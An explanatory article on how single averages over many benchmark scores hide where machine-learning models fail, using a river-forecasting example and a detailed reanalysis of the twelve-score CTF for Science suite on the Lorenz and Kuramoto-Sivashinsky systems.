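# Benchmarks with many scores: what a single average hides about where a learned model fails

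## What a benchmark average says and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers use to compare machine-learning models, which are programs that have learned from data how to predict, classify or answer. Most benchmarks contain several tasks. A task is one thing the model has to do, with its own training and test data. A metric is a formula that compares the model's output on a task with the truth and produces a score. A benchmark with twenty tasks therefore yields at least twenty scores per model, and the organisers usually publish the mean of those scores as the headline result. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) describes the arithmetic mean as the default for GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, three tests of language models.

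To see what an average can hide, suppose two models forecast the water temperature of a river. They are judged by root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. An error in degrees is hard to interpret by itself, so the organisers compare it with the error of a baseline, a trivial method that requires no skill. Here the baseline always predicts the river's average temperature. The organisers rescale the errors so that the baseline scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. If the baseline's error is 4 degrees and a model's is 1, the model scores 75. A model that does worse than the baseline scores below zero.

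The organisers test the models under five sets of conditions, called regimes. In three, the models learn from clean measurements, noisy measurements, or only a few weeks of data. In the other two, the flow of the river changes, and the models forecast at flow rates inside the range of the training data (interpolation) or outside it (extrapolation), for instance in a flood bigger than any on record.

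| Regime | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 95 | 60 |
| Noisy data | 90 | 15 |
| Limited data | 20 | 75 |
| Interpolation | 85 | 70 |
| Extrapolation | 10 | 80 |
| **Mean** | **60** | **60** |

The five scores in a model's column are its profile. The 60 at the bottom is its aggregate score, a single number computed from those five. Both models have an aggregate score of 60, although Model A doesn't score close to 60 in any regime. They perform very differently in use. Model B is barely better than guessing the average when the thermometer is cheap, and Model A is barely better than guessing the average in a flood.

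A total like this is meaningful only if the tasks all draw on a small number of shared abilities. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out that people rarely check this assumption. In *AI Cartography*, a study of more than 4,000 language models on one public leaderboard, they argue that when the assumption fails, the total can mix general ability, quirks of individual benchmarks and near-duplicate questions in unknown proportions.

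### Three consequences of a weighted mean

Almost every aggregate in use is a weighted mean. For a model with scores $s_1$ to $s_n$ on $n$ tasks, it is

$$S = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n$$

where no weight $w$ is negative and the weights add up to 1. The plain average is the special case in which every weight is $1/n$.

In such a sum, a high score on one task compensates for a low score on another. In *Ratings and rankings*, a study of the indices that rank countries and universities, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) interpret the ratio of two weights as the amount by which one variable must rise to offset a one-point fall in the other. With equal weights, that amount is one point, so Model A could fall from 10 to 0 on extrapolation, gain 10 points on limited data and still average 60.

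Because gains on one task can offset deficits on others, a developer can also choose which tasks to improve. A model that trails by 2 points on a ten-task mean needs 20 more points in total to catch up, and these can come from all ten tasks or from just one. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* builds on this arithmetic to analyse how many tasks a developer has to train for specifically to take first place.

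Is compensation a fault? Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, call it questionable, and trace it to an unspoken utilitarian principle: only the total counts. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, also knows an egalitarian rule, which looks at whoever is worst off. Under that rule Model B wins, since its worst score is 15 and Model A's is 10. That is no better for someone whose river never floods but whose thermometer is bad. (Other kinds of mean, some of which punish low scores harder, matter for the speed benchmarks discussed later.)

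The choice of tasks also affects the average, though less visibly. Even when every task has the same weight, organisers weight each kind of task by deciding how many to include. Suppose they add a second noisy-data task, and both models, unchanged, score the same on it as on the first. Model A's mean rises to 65 and Model B's falls to 52.5. If they add a second flood task instead, Model A's mean falls to 51.7 and Model B's rises to 63.3.

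Rankings on real leaderboards also depend on which tasks are included and how they are weighted. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2025) reanalysed the results of 16 models on VTAB, a collection of image tasks, and found that a model with a poor overall rank can dominate when certain tasks get more weight. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) found that different subsets of a benchmark's tasks produce different rankings. Rofin and colleagues suggest letting similar tasks share a single weight, so that the two noisy-data tasks together count as one. This restores the tie in the river example, though somebody still has to decide which tasks are similar.

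Finally, a score on which models differ widely affects the ranking more than one on which they are close together, even when both have the same nominal weight. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who rates her staff by the plain average of publications, teaching and administration. Publications have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 7, and the other two have a variance of 1 each. Because the three are uncorrelated, the squared correlation between each part and the average measures how much of the difference between staff members' averages comes from that part. It is 7/9, or 78%, for publications and 1/9 each for teaching and administration. The paper prints 1/63 for these last two, which must be a slip, since the shares of uncorrelated parts add up to one.

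The dean declared the three criteria equal, but her average mostly reflected publications. Giving all three the same variance would not fully fix this. If teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 and neither correlates with publications, the squared correlation with the average is about 0.66 for teaching and for administration but only 0.23 for publications, so publications would then count least. Benchmark tasks that depend on the same skill have the same effect on the mean, because their scores tend to rise and fall together.

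Models' scores often vary most on tasks that leave room for improvement. If all models score between 95 and 98 on clean data and between 5 and 80 on extrapolation, extrapolation largely determines their order in the average. *The Benchmark Lottery* describes this as an implicit upweighting of the tasks with room for improvement. This weighting may be desirable, since models still differ on the hard tasks, but nobody chose it. Rescaling every task to run from 0 to 100 does not remove the effect, because it aligns the ends of the scales without equalizing how widely the models' scores vary. Dividing each score by the standard deviation of all models' scores on that task does remove it, but a model's score then depends on which other models entered, which makes comparisons from year to year less reliable.

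### Averaging over questions and averaging over tasks

A benchmark's "average" can mean two different numbers. A micro-average is the share of correct answers across all test items pooled together, while a macro-average is the mean of the scores for each task. According to the documentation page *Groups & Benchmarks*, lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program for testing language models, pools items by default and does so for MMLU. MMLU has 57 subjects of very unequal size. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists 1,534 test questions on professional law, 895 on moral scenarios and 100 on abstract algebra, so pooling gives professional law about fifteen times the weight of abstract algebra.

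Averaging over questions and averaging over tasks can rank models in opposite order. Suppose a benchmark has one task with 200 questions and another with 50. Model C gets 160 and 20 right, which is 80% and 40%. Model D gets 140 and 35 right, which is 70% on both. Model C leads 72% to 70% when all the questions are pooled, but Model D leads 70% to 60% when the two task scores are averaged.

A stranger reversal can occur when the models are scored on different mixes of questions, for example because each leaves some unanswered and the organisers drop those from its score.

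| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 40 of 50 (80%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 100 of 250 (40%) |
| Model F | 150 of 200 (75%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 160 of 250 (64%) |

Model E does better than Model F on both the easy and the hard questions, but scores 24 points lower overall because Model F answered mostly easy questions. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) quotes the standard illustration, from Judea Pearl, of a drug that seems to harm both men and women but benefit the population as a whole.

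This strict form of the paradox cannot occur when two models answer the same questions and the metric is the share of correct answers, because the pooled result weights the tasks identically for both. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) warns that with some other metrics, a model with the better average over single samples can score worse when the metric is computed on the whole data set at once. One such metric is F1, which combines false alarms and misses in a ratio whose denominator depends on the model's own predictions.

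Averaging over tasks gives each task equal weight, so a task with very few cases can badly distort the result. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built on people's real long-running conversations, has one test in which the seven participants contribute 1, 4, 4, 20, 39, 123 and 213 cases. A simple word-matching method scores 0.424 averaged over participants and 0.248 pooled over cases. Only the participant with a single case scored above 0.400, so the participant average is higher than the other six participants' scores. The paper reports the pooled figure in its main text, with the participant average beside it.

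The choice of weighting often makes little difference to the ranking. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested 40 models of DNA sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories. Weighting all tasks equally and weighting all categories equally gave almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.988 (1 would be identical). Neither ranking shows that Enformer, which ranks near the middle overall, comes first in three categories, including the binding of proteins that switch genes on and off. Agreement between the two averages is evidence that the ranking is stable, but the top model may not be the best for a given job.

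### The common task framework

Reducing results to a ranked number is part of what the computational linguist Mark Liberman named the common task framework. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework as having a public training data set, competitors who all work on the same task, and a referee. The referee runs each entry against a test set whose true answers the competitors never see, and scores it by a rule that everyone knows in advance. A public leaderboard lists the results.

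The hidden test set matters because people who score their own models can pick their best attempt, even without meaning to cheat. Kutz and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They trained a small neural network to fit a wavy, rising curve from noisy points between 20 and 40 on the horizontal axis, then tested it from 0 to 50, so that it had to extrapolate at both ends. They repeated this 1,000 times, changing only the network's random starting values. The fit to the training data hardly varied, but the test error ranged from about 29 to 185, with an average of 67. Someone who reported only the best run would have shown an error less than half the average.

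In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) gives such challenges much of the credit for machine learning's progress, along with the sharing of data and code. He says a challenge defines the problem and draws competitors, and its metric reduces a research contribution "essentially to a single number" that others can reproduce. Once the number is public and anyone can rerun the work behind it, researchers everywhere try to improve on it, and each new leader prompts further attempts. He even argues that if the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012 hadn't happened, other methods could have filled the same role. That claim can't be tested, but it fits his observation that challenges drove large gains on faces, fingerprints and speech in the decades before. He also concedes that a contest on its own proves little, since random tweaks can decide a close one.

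### The case for one number

A contest with a prize needs a winner, and a profile of separate scores often doesn't identify one. Neither river model beats the other in every regime, so ranking them requires a rule for combining their scores. Tracking a single score over time also lets researchers tell whether their field has improved since last year, which is unclear when five scores move in different directions.

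A single number also makes selective quotation harder. From the table above, Model A's developer could truthfully claim first place on clean data, noisy data and interpolation, and Model B's developer could claim first place on limited data and extrapolation. If the organisers fix the aggregate before anyone competes, neither developer can choose which scores decide the overall ranking. This matters more when a benchmark reports many scores, because developers have more results to pick from.

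Averaging can also reduce the chance error that each score carries from its particular test items, because the errors partly cancel. The variance formula that Longjohn and colleagues give implies that the plain mean of five equally uncertain and independent scores has a standard error about 45% as large as that of each score alone. The reduction is smaller if the errors tend to go in the same direction.

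*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) reports a singular focus on optimising the measure in communities that have adopted the framework. It treats this as a drawback but still recommends the framework.

Organisers can publish the individual scores alongside their average, as in the first case. Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, grant that "scoring is by nature reductive" and give each method twelve scores for forecasting two chaotic systems, plus their average. Their results show how much the average leaves out about where each method fails. A 2026 contest on one of the two systems, the Lorenz equations, then shows how competitors behave when the average decides the winner. The Virtual Cell Challenge, in which entrants predict what happens in a cell when researchers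 turn down a gene, tests whether equal weights keep three metrics equally important. Weather models test whether good average accuracy carries over to record-breaking events. The remaining cases concern which kind of mean to use (speed benchmarks for coding agents), how to merge several metrics into one ranking (HELM MMLU), and whether one number might be enough (leaderboards for language models).

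## Twelve scores for forecasting two chaotic systems: how the suite is built

Scientific machine learning uses learned models to predict systems that obey physical laws, such as flames, fluids and the weather. Wyder and colleagues presented their suite of scores at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, because they considered the field's published comparisons unreliable. Authors compare a new method with "weak baselines", meaning poor competing methods, and report the runs that went well. Each paper uses its own data and error measure. Authors can also usually see the test answers while they develop their methods.

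Researchers can already download large shared collections of simulated physics, such as The Well and PDEBench, but they still score themselves and can pick their best run. Wyder and colleagues therefore want a referee to score models on a hidden test set. They chose Kaggle, a website that hosts data contests. In their conference slides, they promise a leaderboard that shows how many submissions each team has made, because a team can still get a lucky result by submitting often. The *Datasets* page of the CTF for Science documentation lists, for each data set, an official version whose test data the organisers keep back.

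For the first published results, however, the organisers ran a dozen well-known methods themselves. They tuned each one on a slice of the training data, without using the test data. Every method got up to eight hours of tuning per task on the same kind of graphics processor, which partly answers the complaint about weak opponents. The organisers then retrained each tuned method five times, using different random starting values where the method had any, and published the mean of the five runs instead of the best.

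### The Lorenz and Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equations

Both systems in the suite are textbook examples of chaos. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz boiled down the motion of a fluid heated from below to three numbers that change over time:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \sigma(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = rx - xz - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - bz$$

Here $x$ is the speed at which the fluid turns over, $y$ is the temperature difference between the rising and the sinking fluid, and $z$ measures how far the temperature profile from bottom to top departs from a straight line. The constants $\sigma$, $r$ and $b$ describe the fluid and the strength of the heating. With the usual values of 10, 28 and 8/3, the point $(x, y, z)$ loops around one of two centres and switches to the other after an irregular number of loops, tracing a path that looks like a pair of butterfly wings.

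The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation describes a whole line of values, for instance the shape of a flame front:

$$u_t + u\,u_x + u_{xx} + \mu\,u_{xxxx} = 0$$

The subscripts $t$ and $x$ stand for rates of change in time and along the line. The term $u_{xx}$ makes long ripples grow, $\mu\,u_{xxxx}$ damps short ones, and $u\,u_x$ passes energy from the long ripples to the short. Together they produce ridges that keep merging and splitting. Wyder and colleagues simulate the equation at 1,024 points on a line whose ends are joined, so a method has to predict 1,024 numbers at each time step, compared with three for Lorenz.

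Both systems are unpredictable far ahead, even though their equations contain no randomness, because two almost identical starting states drift apart exponentially. The Lyapunov time is the time in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. For the Lorenz system with the usual constants, it is about 1.1 units of time, or 22 of the suite's steps, which CTF for Science gives as 0.05 units each. An error of one millionth in the starting point therefore grows as large as the butterfly after about 350 steps. Each further decimal digit of accuracy delays this by only about 50 steps, while the suite's forecasts run for 1,000.

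Comparing forecast and truth step by step that far ahead would favor the wrong model. Suppose a model has learned the Lorenz equations almost perfectly, but its path has diverged from the true one. At any given moment, forecast and truth are then like two independent draws from the same distribution, and the root-mean-square difference between them is $\sqrt{2}$ times the distribution's standard deviation. A model that always predicts the long-run average has an error of only one standard deviation, so the nearly perfect model's error would be about 40% larger. Wyder and colleagues accept this and call predicting the mean the "rational" baseline at long range.

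The suite scores short and long forecasts differently. A short forecast should match the true path, just as a weather forecast should match tomorrow's weather. A long forecast only has to produce the right kind of behaviour in the right proportions, just as a climate projection may get the number of hot days right without predicting which days they will be.

### What competitors receive and return

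For each system, a competitor receives ten training files and returns nine predictions. The referee calculates twelve scores, E1 to E12, from those predictions. Each file is a table with one row per time step.

E1 and E2 measure forecasting under the best conditions. The competitor receives 10,000 clean steps and returns the next 1,000. E1 compares the first steps of the forecast with the true data, and E2 compares the statistics of its last steps with those of the true data.

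E3 to E6 add noise to the 10,000 steps because real sensors are noisy, and a method that needs measurements accurate to one part in a million is rarely useful with them. At a medium noise level, the competitor returns a cleaned-up version of all 10,000 steps (E3) and a forecast of the next 1,000, which is scored only on its long-run statistics (E4). E5 and E6 repeat this at a high noise level. The project's documentation, CTF for Science's *Evaluation Metrics*, calls E4 and E6 "short-time" forecasts but lists the long-run formula for both, as the paper does.

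E7 to E10 use 100 steps of training data instead of 10,000. (The 100 comes from the paper's table of file sizes; the same documentation page gives 51.) For Lorenz, 100 steps cover six or seven loops of the butterfly-shaped attractor, and the competitor must forecast ten times as many steps. E7 scores the start of the forecast and E8 its long-run statistics, both with clean training data. E9 and E10 repeat these scores with noisy training data.

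E11 and E12 test forecasts when a constant in the system's equation changes, such as $r$ in the Lorenz system. The competitor receives three clean runs of 10,000 steps, each with a different and undisclosed value of the constant, and forecasts a run with another value. That value is inside the range of the three for E11 (interpolation) and outside it for E12 (extrapolation). Both scores use only the opening steps of the forecast.

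This is easier than extrapolating to the flood in the river example, because the competitor also gets the last 100 steps of the run to be forecast before the forecast starts. A method could in principle ignore the three long runs and forecast from those 100 clean steps alone, which is what E7 tests. A high E12 therefore doesn't prove that a method has learned how the system depends on the constant.

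### From an error to a score

The short forecasts and the cleaned-up data share one formula. If $X$ is the true table of values and $\hat{X}$ the predicted one, the relative error is

$$S_{\text{short}} = \frac{\lVert X - \hat{X} \rVert}{\lVert X \rVert}$$

where the double bars mean: square every entry, add up the squares and take the root. For E3 and E5 the tables cover all 10,000 steps. For the short forecasts they cover only the first $k$. The paper leaves $k$ open, but Lu (2026), in *Metric-Aware Hybrid Forecasting for the CTF4Science Lorenz Challenge*, gives it as 20 for a later contest on the Lorenz data.

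The score is then

$$E = 100\,(1 - S)$$

If the truth at a single Lorenz step is (10, 10, 25) and the prediction is (11, 9, 27), the errors are 1, −1 and 2. The numerator is then $\sqrt{6}$, or 2.45, and the denominator is $\sqrt{825}$, or 28.7, which gives a relative error of 0.085 and a score of 91.5. A perfect prediction scores 100, and an all-zero prediction scores 0 because its error is exactly as large as the truth. The score has no lower limit. An error twice as large as the truth scores −100, and an error fifty times as large scores −4,900.

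Guessing zero is an odd baseline for the Lorenz system, because $z$ is always positive and averages well over 20. Predicting only the average of each variable scores 51.71 on E1. For the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, whose values vary around zero, the same method scores −3.39. The two systems' short scores therefore have different zero points in practice. As in the river example, a Lorenz score of 75 on E1 would shrink to 48 on a scale where predicting the average scores 0. Wyder and colleagues partly allow for this by reporting both trivial methods and using the average as the reference for Lorenz and zero for Kuramoto-Sivashinsky.

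Twenty Lorenz steps cover one unit of time, a little over one loop of the attractor. A small starting error grows only about two and a half times in that time, so E1 mostly measures whether a method gets the local motion right. It can't distinguish a method that stays accurate for 50 steps from one that stays accurate for 300.

**Long forecasts of the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation.** A Fourier transform splits the pattern along the ring into waves that fit around it once, twice, three times and so on. The power spectrum lists how strong each wave is. Two patterns with ridges in different places can have the same spectrum, which is the point of using it. Wyder and colleagues take the logarithm of the power,

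$$P = \ln \lvert \mathrm{FFT}(u) \rvert^2$$

and compute the relative error of $P$ in the same way as above, over the final steps of the forecast and the 100 longest waves.

The logarithm conflicts with the paper's statement that a forecast of zeros scores 0 here too, because zeros have no power in any wave and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In the CTF for Science project's software, the function *ctf4science.eval_module.long_time_forecast_spatio_temporal* compares spectra averaged over the final steps, and its description mentions no logarithm. Without one, a forecast of zeros does score 0, as it does in the published results. The choice matters because a logarithm gives the faint short waves a large weight in the error, which the few strongest waves would otherwise determine almost entirely.

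**Long forecasts of the Lorenz system.** Three numbers have no pattern in space, so the referee compares histograms. It sorts the last 500 predicted values of $x$ into 41 bins, does the same with the true values, and adds up the absolute differences between the bins. Written with $h$ for the true histogram and $\hat{h}$ for the predicted one, the error is

$$S_{\text{long}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=x,y,z} \frac{\lVert h_j - \hat{h}_j \rVert_1}{\lVert h_j \rVert_1}$$

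In words, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the two histograms, divided by the size of the true one and averaged over $x$, $y$ and $z$. Suppose there were four bins, with true shares of 10, 40, 40 and 10% and predicted shares of 20, 30, 30 and 20%. The differences add up to 40%, so the score is 60. Here 20% of the values are in the wrong bin, and each percent lowers the score by two points.

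These scores therefore cannot fall below −100, which would mean that every value is in the wrong bin. A constant prediction also scores badly. It gets $100(2p - 1)$, where $p$ is the share of true values in its bin. Predicting all zeros scores −93.33 on E2, so on average only about one true value in thirty falls in the same bin as zero. The documentation's general statement that 0 means "predicting all zeros" is therefore wrong for the long Lorenz scores, as Wyder and colleagues acknowledge in a figure caption. On those scores, 0 means that half of the values are in the wrong bin.

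The histogram ignores the order of the values, so a forecast played backwards would score the same. As Lu points out, the score also doesn't test whether $x$, $y$ and $z$ fit together at any given moment. Competitors in the 2026 contest exploited this. Even a model with the right equations will score slightly below 100 once its path has separated from the true one, because two stretches of 500 steps from the same system fill the bins a little differently.

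### From twelve scores to one

The aggregate score for each system is the plain mean of E1 to E12. With equal weights, the organisers don't have to argue about which task matters most. Noisy data (E3 to E6) and limited data (E7 to E10) each make up a third of the total. Extrapolation makes up a twelfth, so a method whose extrapolation score drops from a perfect 100 to −100 loses 16.7 points overall.

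The organisers clip every score to the range from −100 to 100 before they average, because one very bad forecast could otherwise dominate the result. A method with eleven scores of 80 and one of −5,000 would average −343 without clipping and 65 with it. However, a score of −100 can then mean either an error twice the size of the truth or a forecast that diverges to infinity.

The paper doesn't always apply its clipping rule. Its appendix tests several pretrained forecasting models without further training, and for one of them, Panda, it reports Kuramoto-Sivashinsky scores of −171.75 on E7 and −103.81 on E11. The reported average of −96.14 includes these unclipped values. With clipping, it would be −89.8, and Panda would move ahead of another model, Moirai, which has −93.79.

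A method that cannot produce a result for a task scores −100 on it. If the organisers left missing tasks out of the mean, competitors could raise their averages by skipping their worst tasks. But a file of zeros scores 0 on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky data, so a competitor whose method can't do one of those tasks gains 8.3 points on the mean by submitting zeros rather than nothing.

The last rule is that the scores apply to a method, not to one trained model, so a competitor may fit and tune a new model for each task. This makes sense if the goal is to help a scientist choose a method for a given problem, since she would train it on her own data anyway. But the profile then describes up to nine separately tuned models, and readers shouldn't expect any one of them to achieve all twelve scores.

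### Conditions without a score

Arranged by the data a method gets and by what counts, the twelve scores leave several cells empty:

| Data | Opening steps | Long-run statistics | Cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 clean steps | E1 | E2 | not needed |
| 10,000 noisy steps | – | E4, E6 | E3, E5 |
| 100 clean steps | E7 | E8 | not needed |
| 100 noisy steps | E9 | E10 | – |
| New constant, inside the range | E11 | – | not needed |
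| New constant, outside the range | E12 | – | not needed |

The suite has no score for short forecasts from a long, noisy record, although forecasting from noisy sensor data is a common task. The only short forecast from noisy data is E9, which gives the method just 100 steps to learn from.

The bottom two rows test even less, since E11 and E12 use clean data and count only the opening steps. Kutz and colleagues, who proposed the suite, treat extrapolation as the overarching goal in the sciences. Their paper announced four scores for new constants, including some for noisy data, but defined only two, and the finished suite has the same two. The short window matters most here, because changing a constant can change a system's long-run behaviour. When $r$ is below about 24, for example, the Lorenz system eventually settles into a steady state instead of staying chaotic. Twenty steps are far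 too few to show whether a model predicts such a change correctly. The organisers go further in a follow-up contest on nuclear reactor data, which opened in June 2026. Under the schedule that CTF for Science published, they re-run the top entries on their own hardware for a held-out range of constants.

Each score also comes from a single test run. With a 20-step window, the five short Lorenz scores depend on 100 rows of three numbers, so 300 numbers determine five twelfths of the average. Steps 21 to 500 of every Lorenz forecast do not count. Some parts of the Lorenz attractor are much easier to forecast from than others, and retraining the model five times from different random values doesn't average out the effect of the starting point.

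*The Seismic Wavefield Common Task Framework*, by Yermakov, Zhao and colleagues, extends this approach to earthquake waves. The project's documentation lists the same scores, E1 to E12, for sea surface temperatures and for strain measurements from an underwater cable.

No score measures computing time either, although the methods took anywhere from under a second to more than four hours to train and forecast on the first Lorenz task. Wyder and colleagues report these times only as a rough indication, because they depend on the hardware and the quality of the code. They call control the most notable omission and plan to add it. Controlling a system requires predicting how it will respond to interventions, and the training files for the two equations contain none.

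## Where each method failed on the twelve scores, and what the average showed

Wyder and colleagues ran thirteen methods on the Lorenz system and twelve of them on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation (KS in the table). Most are neural networks, and the rest fit a linear rule or search for an equation. The last two columns give each method's mean over the twelve scores.

| Method | How it works | Lorenz | KS |
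|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | A neural network reads the series step by step and carries a memory forward | 64.54 | 12.26 |
| DeepONet | A pair of neural networks learns to turn one whole function into another | 57.80 | −12.46 |
| Reservoir computer | The data drive a large random network that never changes, and training fits only the layer that reads it out | 54.87 | 18.32 |
| KAN | A neural network learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight | 47.28 | 9.19 |
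| ODE-LSTM | An LSTM's memory also changes continuously between steps | 41.67 | 18.57 |
| SpaceTime | A neural network stacks many simple linear recurrences | 39.46 | −55.05 |
| Opt DMD | A linear fit describes the data as patterns that oscillate and grow or decay | 20.62 | 9.11 |
| FNO | A neural network splits the data into waves and learns how to change each one | 20.51 | −1.28 |
| SINDy | A search through a library of candidate terms looks for a short equation that fits | 19.19 | −3.54 |
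| PyKoopman | A change of variables makes the system evolve almost linearly | 8.33 | −1.58 |
| Neural ODE | A neural network learns the rate of change, and a solver adds it up over time | 3.38 | −31.81 |
| Higher-order DMD | A linear fit like Opt DMD uses several past steps at once | 0.94 | −33.57 |
| PINN | A neural network learns to fit the data and satisfy a known equation together | −8.48 | not run |
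| *Always the average* | Baseline | −4.73 | −2.76 |
| *Always zero* | Baseline | −39.00 | 0.00 |

The two rankings agree only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.56. DeepONet comes second on Lorenz and ninth on the other system, and SpaceTime drops from sixth to last.

SINDy's Lorenz average is unreliable because its four limited-data scores, including the spread between runs, match ODE-LSTM's to the second decimal. The match is almost certainly a copying error.

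### The LSTM's lead on the Lorenz system

These are the full profiles of the three leading methods, next to the baseline that always predicts the average.

| Score | LSTM | DeepONet | Reservoir | Always the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: short forecast, clean data | 99.34 | 99.11 | 99.91 | 51.71 |
| E2: long forecast, clean data | 52.37 | 45.28 | 56.72 | −91.20 |
| E3: cleaning, medium noise | 97.42 | 96.23 | 97.41 | 54.88 |
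| E4: long forecast, medium noise | 50.75 | 62.32 | −33.49 | −91.87 |
| E5: cleaning, high noise | 96.44 | 91.84 | 95.07 | 56.50 |
| E6: long forecast, high noise | 72.13 | 14.35 | 18.99 | −91.33 |
| E7: short forecast, 100 clean steps | 66.61 | 21.84 | 65.21 | 65.97 |
| E8: long forecast, 100 clean steps | 32.75 | 40.75 | 61.92 | −91.07 |
| E9: short forecast, 100 noisy steps | 36.39 | 34.53 | 45.41 | 51.93 |
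| E10: long forecast, 100 noisy steps | 29.57 | 25.15 | −48.51 | −90.27 |
| E11: interpolation | 80.58 | 85.52 | 99.80 | 57.08 |
| E12: extrapolation | 60.11 | 76.68 | 99.97 | 60.88 |
| **Mean** | **64.54** | **57.80** | **54.87** | **−4.73** |

The LSTM's average is 9.7 points above the reservoir's, yet each method is ahead on six of the twelve scores. The LSTM's lead comes entirely from E4, E6 and E10, the long forecasts from noisy data, where it is ahead by 215 points in total. The reservoir is ahead by a total of 99 points on the other nine scores.

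On extrapolation, the reservoir's score of 99.97 means that its error is 0.03% of the size of the true values, while the LSTM's error is 40%. Someone with clean measurements of a system whose settings are about to change would therefore pick the much worse method by following the average, although the average would be a good guide for someone with a noisy sensor who needs only the long-run statistics.

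The reservoir seems to extrapolate at least partly from the three long runs with other constants in E12, although E12 also supplies the last 100 clean steps before the forecast begins. Given 100 clean steps and nothing else, it scores only 65.21 (E7), though that could also be because the stretch of the attractor tested in E7 is much harder.

The LSTM has no very low scores. Its worst is 29.57, higher than any other method's worst score on this system, so it would also rank first under the egalitarian rule, which compares methods only by their worst scores.

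### Compared with always predicting the average

On E12, which tests extrapolation, the LSTM scores 60.11, while a baseline that predicts each variable's average value at every step scores 60.88. The LSTM leads overall but shows no skill on this test. Only three of the thirteen methods beat the baseline on E12. These were the reservoir, DeepONet, and the PINN, and the PINN's margin was less than a point.

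E7 is similar. The LSTM's 66.61 is 0.64 points above the baseline, but its score varies by about 6 points between training runs. Only higher-order DMD scores higher on E7, at 66.85. Its scores on E1, E3 and E5 are within 0.06 points of the baseline's, so it has probably learned to predict something very close to the average.

On E9, the short forecast from 100 noisy steps, the baseline scores 51.93, better than all thirteen methods. The averages don't show this, and neither would a table of ranks that left out the baseline.

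High scores can also need comparing with something other than the two baselines. On E3, a cleaning task, the five best methods score between 96 and 98, against 55 for the average. But the natural no-skill answer is to return the noisy file unchanged, which would also score well if the noise is small compared with the signal. Wyder and colleagues' results don't include that comparison.

### Unequal scales: 48 points on one score, 191 on another

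The LSTM scores 66.61 on E7 and 52.37 on E2. Its E2 score is lower but represents much more skill, because the baseline scores 65.97 on E7 and −91.20 on E2. A score of zero corresponds to a different level of performance for short and long forecasts because the two error formulas differ.

The organisers gave each of the twelve scores a weight of one twelfth, but scores with a wider range between no skill and perfection can change the average more. Going from no skill to perfection gains a method 48 points on E1 and 191 points on E2, so the long forecast counts about four times as much. Over the whole suite, the distance from the baseline to a perfect result is 1,257 points, and the five long forecasts make up 956 of them, or 76%. As a result, the average mostly measures performance on histograms.

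The rescaling from the river example puts all twelve on a common scale. If $b$ is the baseline's score on a task and $s$ is the method's, the rescaled score is

$$s' = 100\,\frac{s - b}{100 - b}$$

The LSTM's score goes from 52.37 to 75 on E2, from 66.61 to 2 on E7, and from 60.11 to −2 on E12. The right-hand column below is recalculated from the published scores, and Wyder and colleagues do not report it.

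| Method | Published mean | Mean after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir computer | 54.87 | 61.2 |
| LSTM | 64.54 | 55.8 |
| DeepONet | 57.80 | 45.7 |
| KAN | 47.28 | 34.6 |
| ODE-LSTM | 41.67 | 32.2 |
| Opt DMD | 20.62 | 10.9 |
| SpaceTime | 39.46 | 7.1 |
| Always the average | −4.73 | 0.0 |

After rescaling, the reservoir and the LSTM swap places. SpaceTime's average drops most, because it did well on long forecasts but fell short of the baseline on most of the other scores. It goes from the published 39.46 to 7.1, which puts it behind Opt DMD. Rescaling also changes which method has the best worst score. It is now the reservoir, at −14, against −32 for the LSTM.

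The new order isn't the true one either. Rescaling stretches the scores for short forecasts, E7 by a factor of almost three, so a bad short forecast now lowers the mean a lot. DeepONet gets −130 on E7. Clipping that to −100 would raise its mean to 48.2, but it would still be third.

The choice of baseline matters more. Always predicting the average is a very weak baseline for a score that compares histograms, because it puts every value into a single bin. Copying the last 500 values of the clean training data also takes no skill, but it would fill the bins in roughly the right proportions. Measured against that baseline, the LSTM's 75 on E2 would fall a great deal, perhaps to zero. So which method leads on the Lorenz system depends on which baseline scores zero, and in the published average that baseline is an accidental result of the choice of error formulas.

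### How much the runs differ

Wyder and colleagues report each score as the mean of five runs, along with its spread (the standard deviation across those runs). Scores for short forecasts and cleaning hardly vary for the leading methods, but scores for long forecasts vary enormously. The reservoir's −33.49 on E4 has a spread of 70 points, DeepONet's 45.28 on E2 has a spread of 41, and KAN's 20.53 on E2 has a spread of 59. The scale runs from −100 to 100, so these means are a poor guide to what the next run would score.

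These scores also carry most of the hidden weight and put the LSTM ahead. In the published tables the spread beside every average is 0.00, apparently because the organisers computed each average once, from the mean scores. If the spreads on different scores are assumed to be independent, the average of a single run varies by roughly 3 points for the LSTM and 7 for the reservoir. With five runs each, the LSTM's 9.7-point lead is between two and three standard errors, so it probably isn't due to luck in training. With one run each, the reservoir would have come out ahead roughly one time in nine. DeepONet's 2.9-point lead over the reservoir, which decides second place, is smaller than its standard error.

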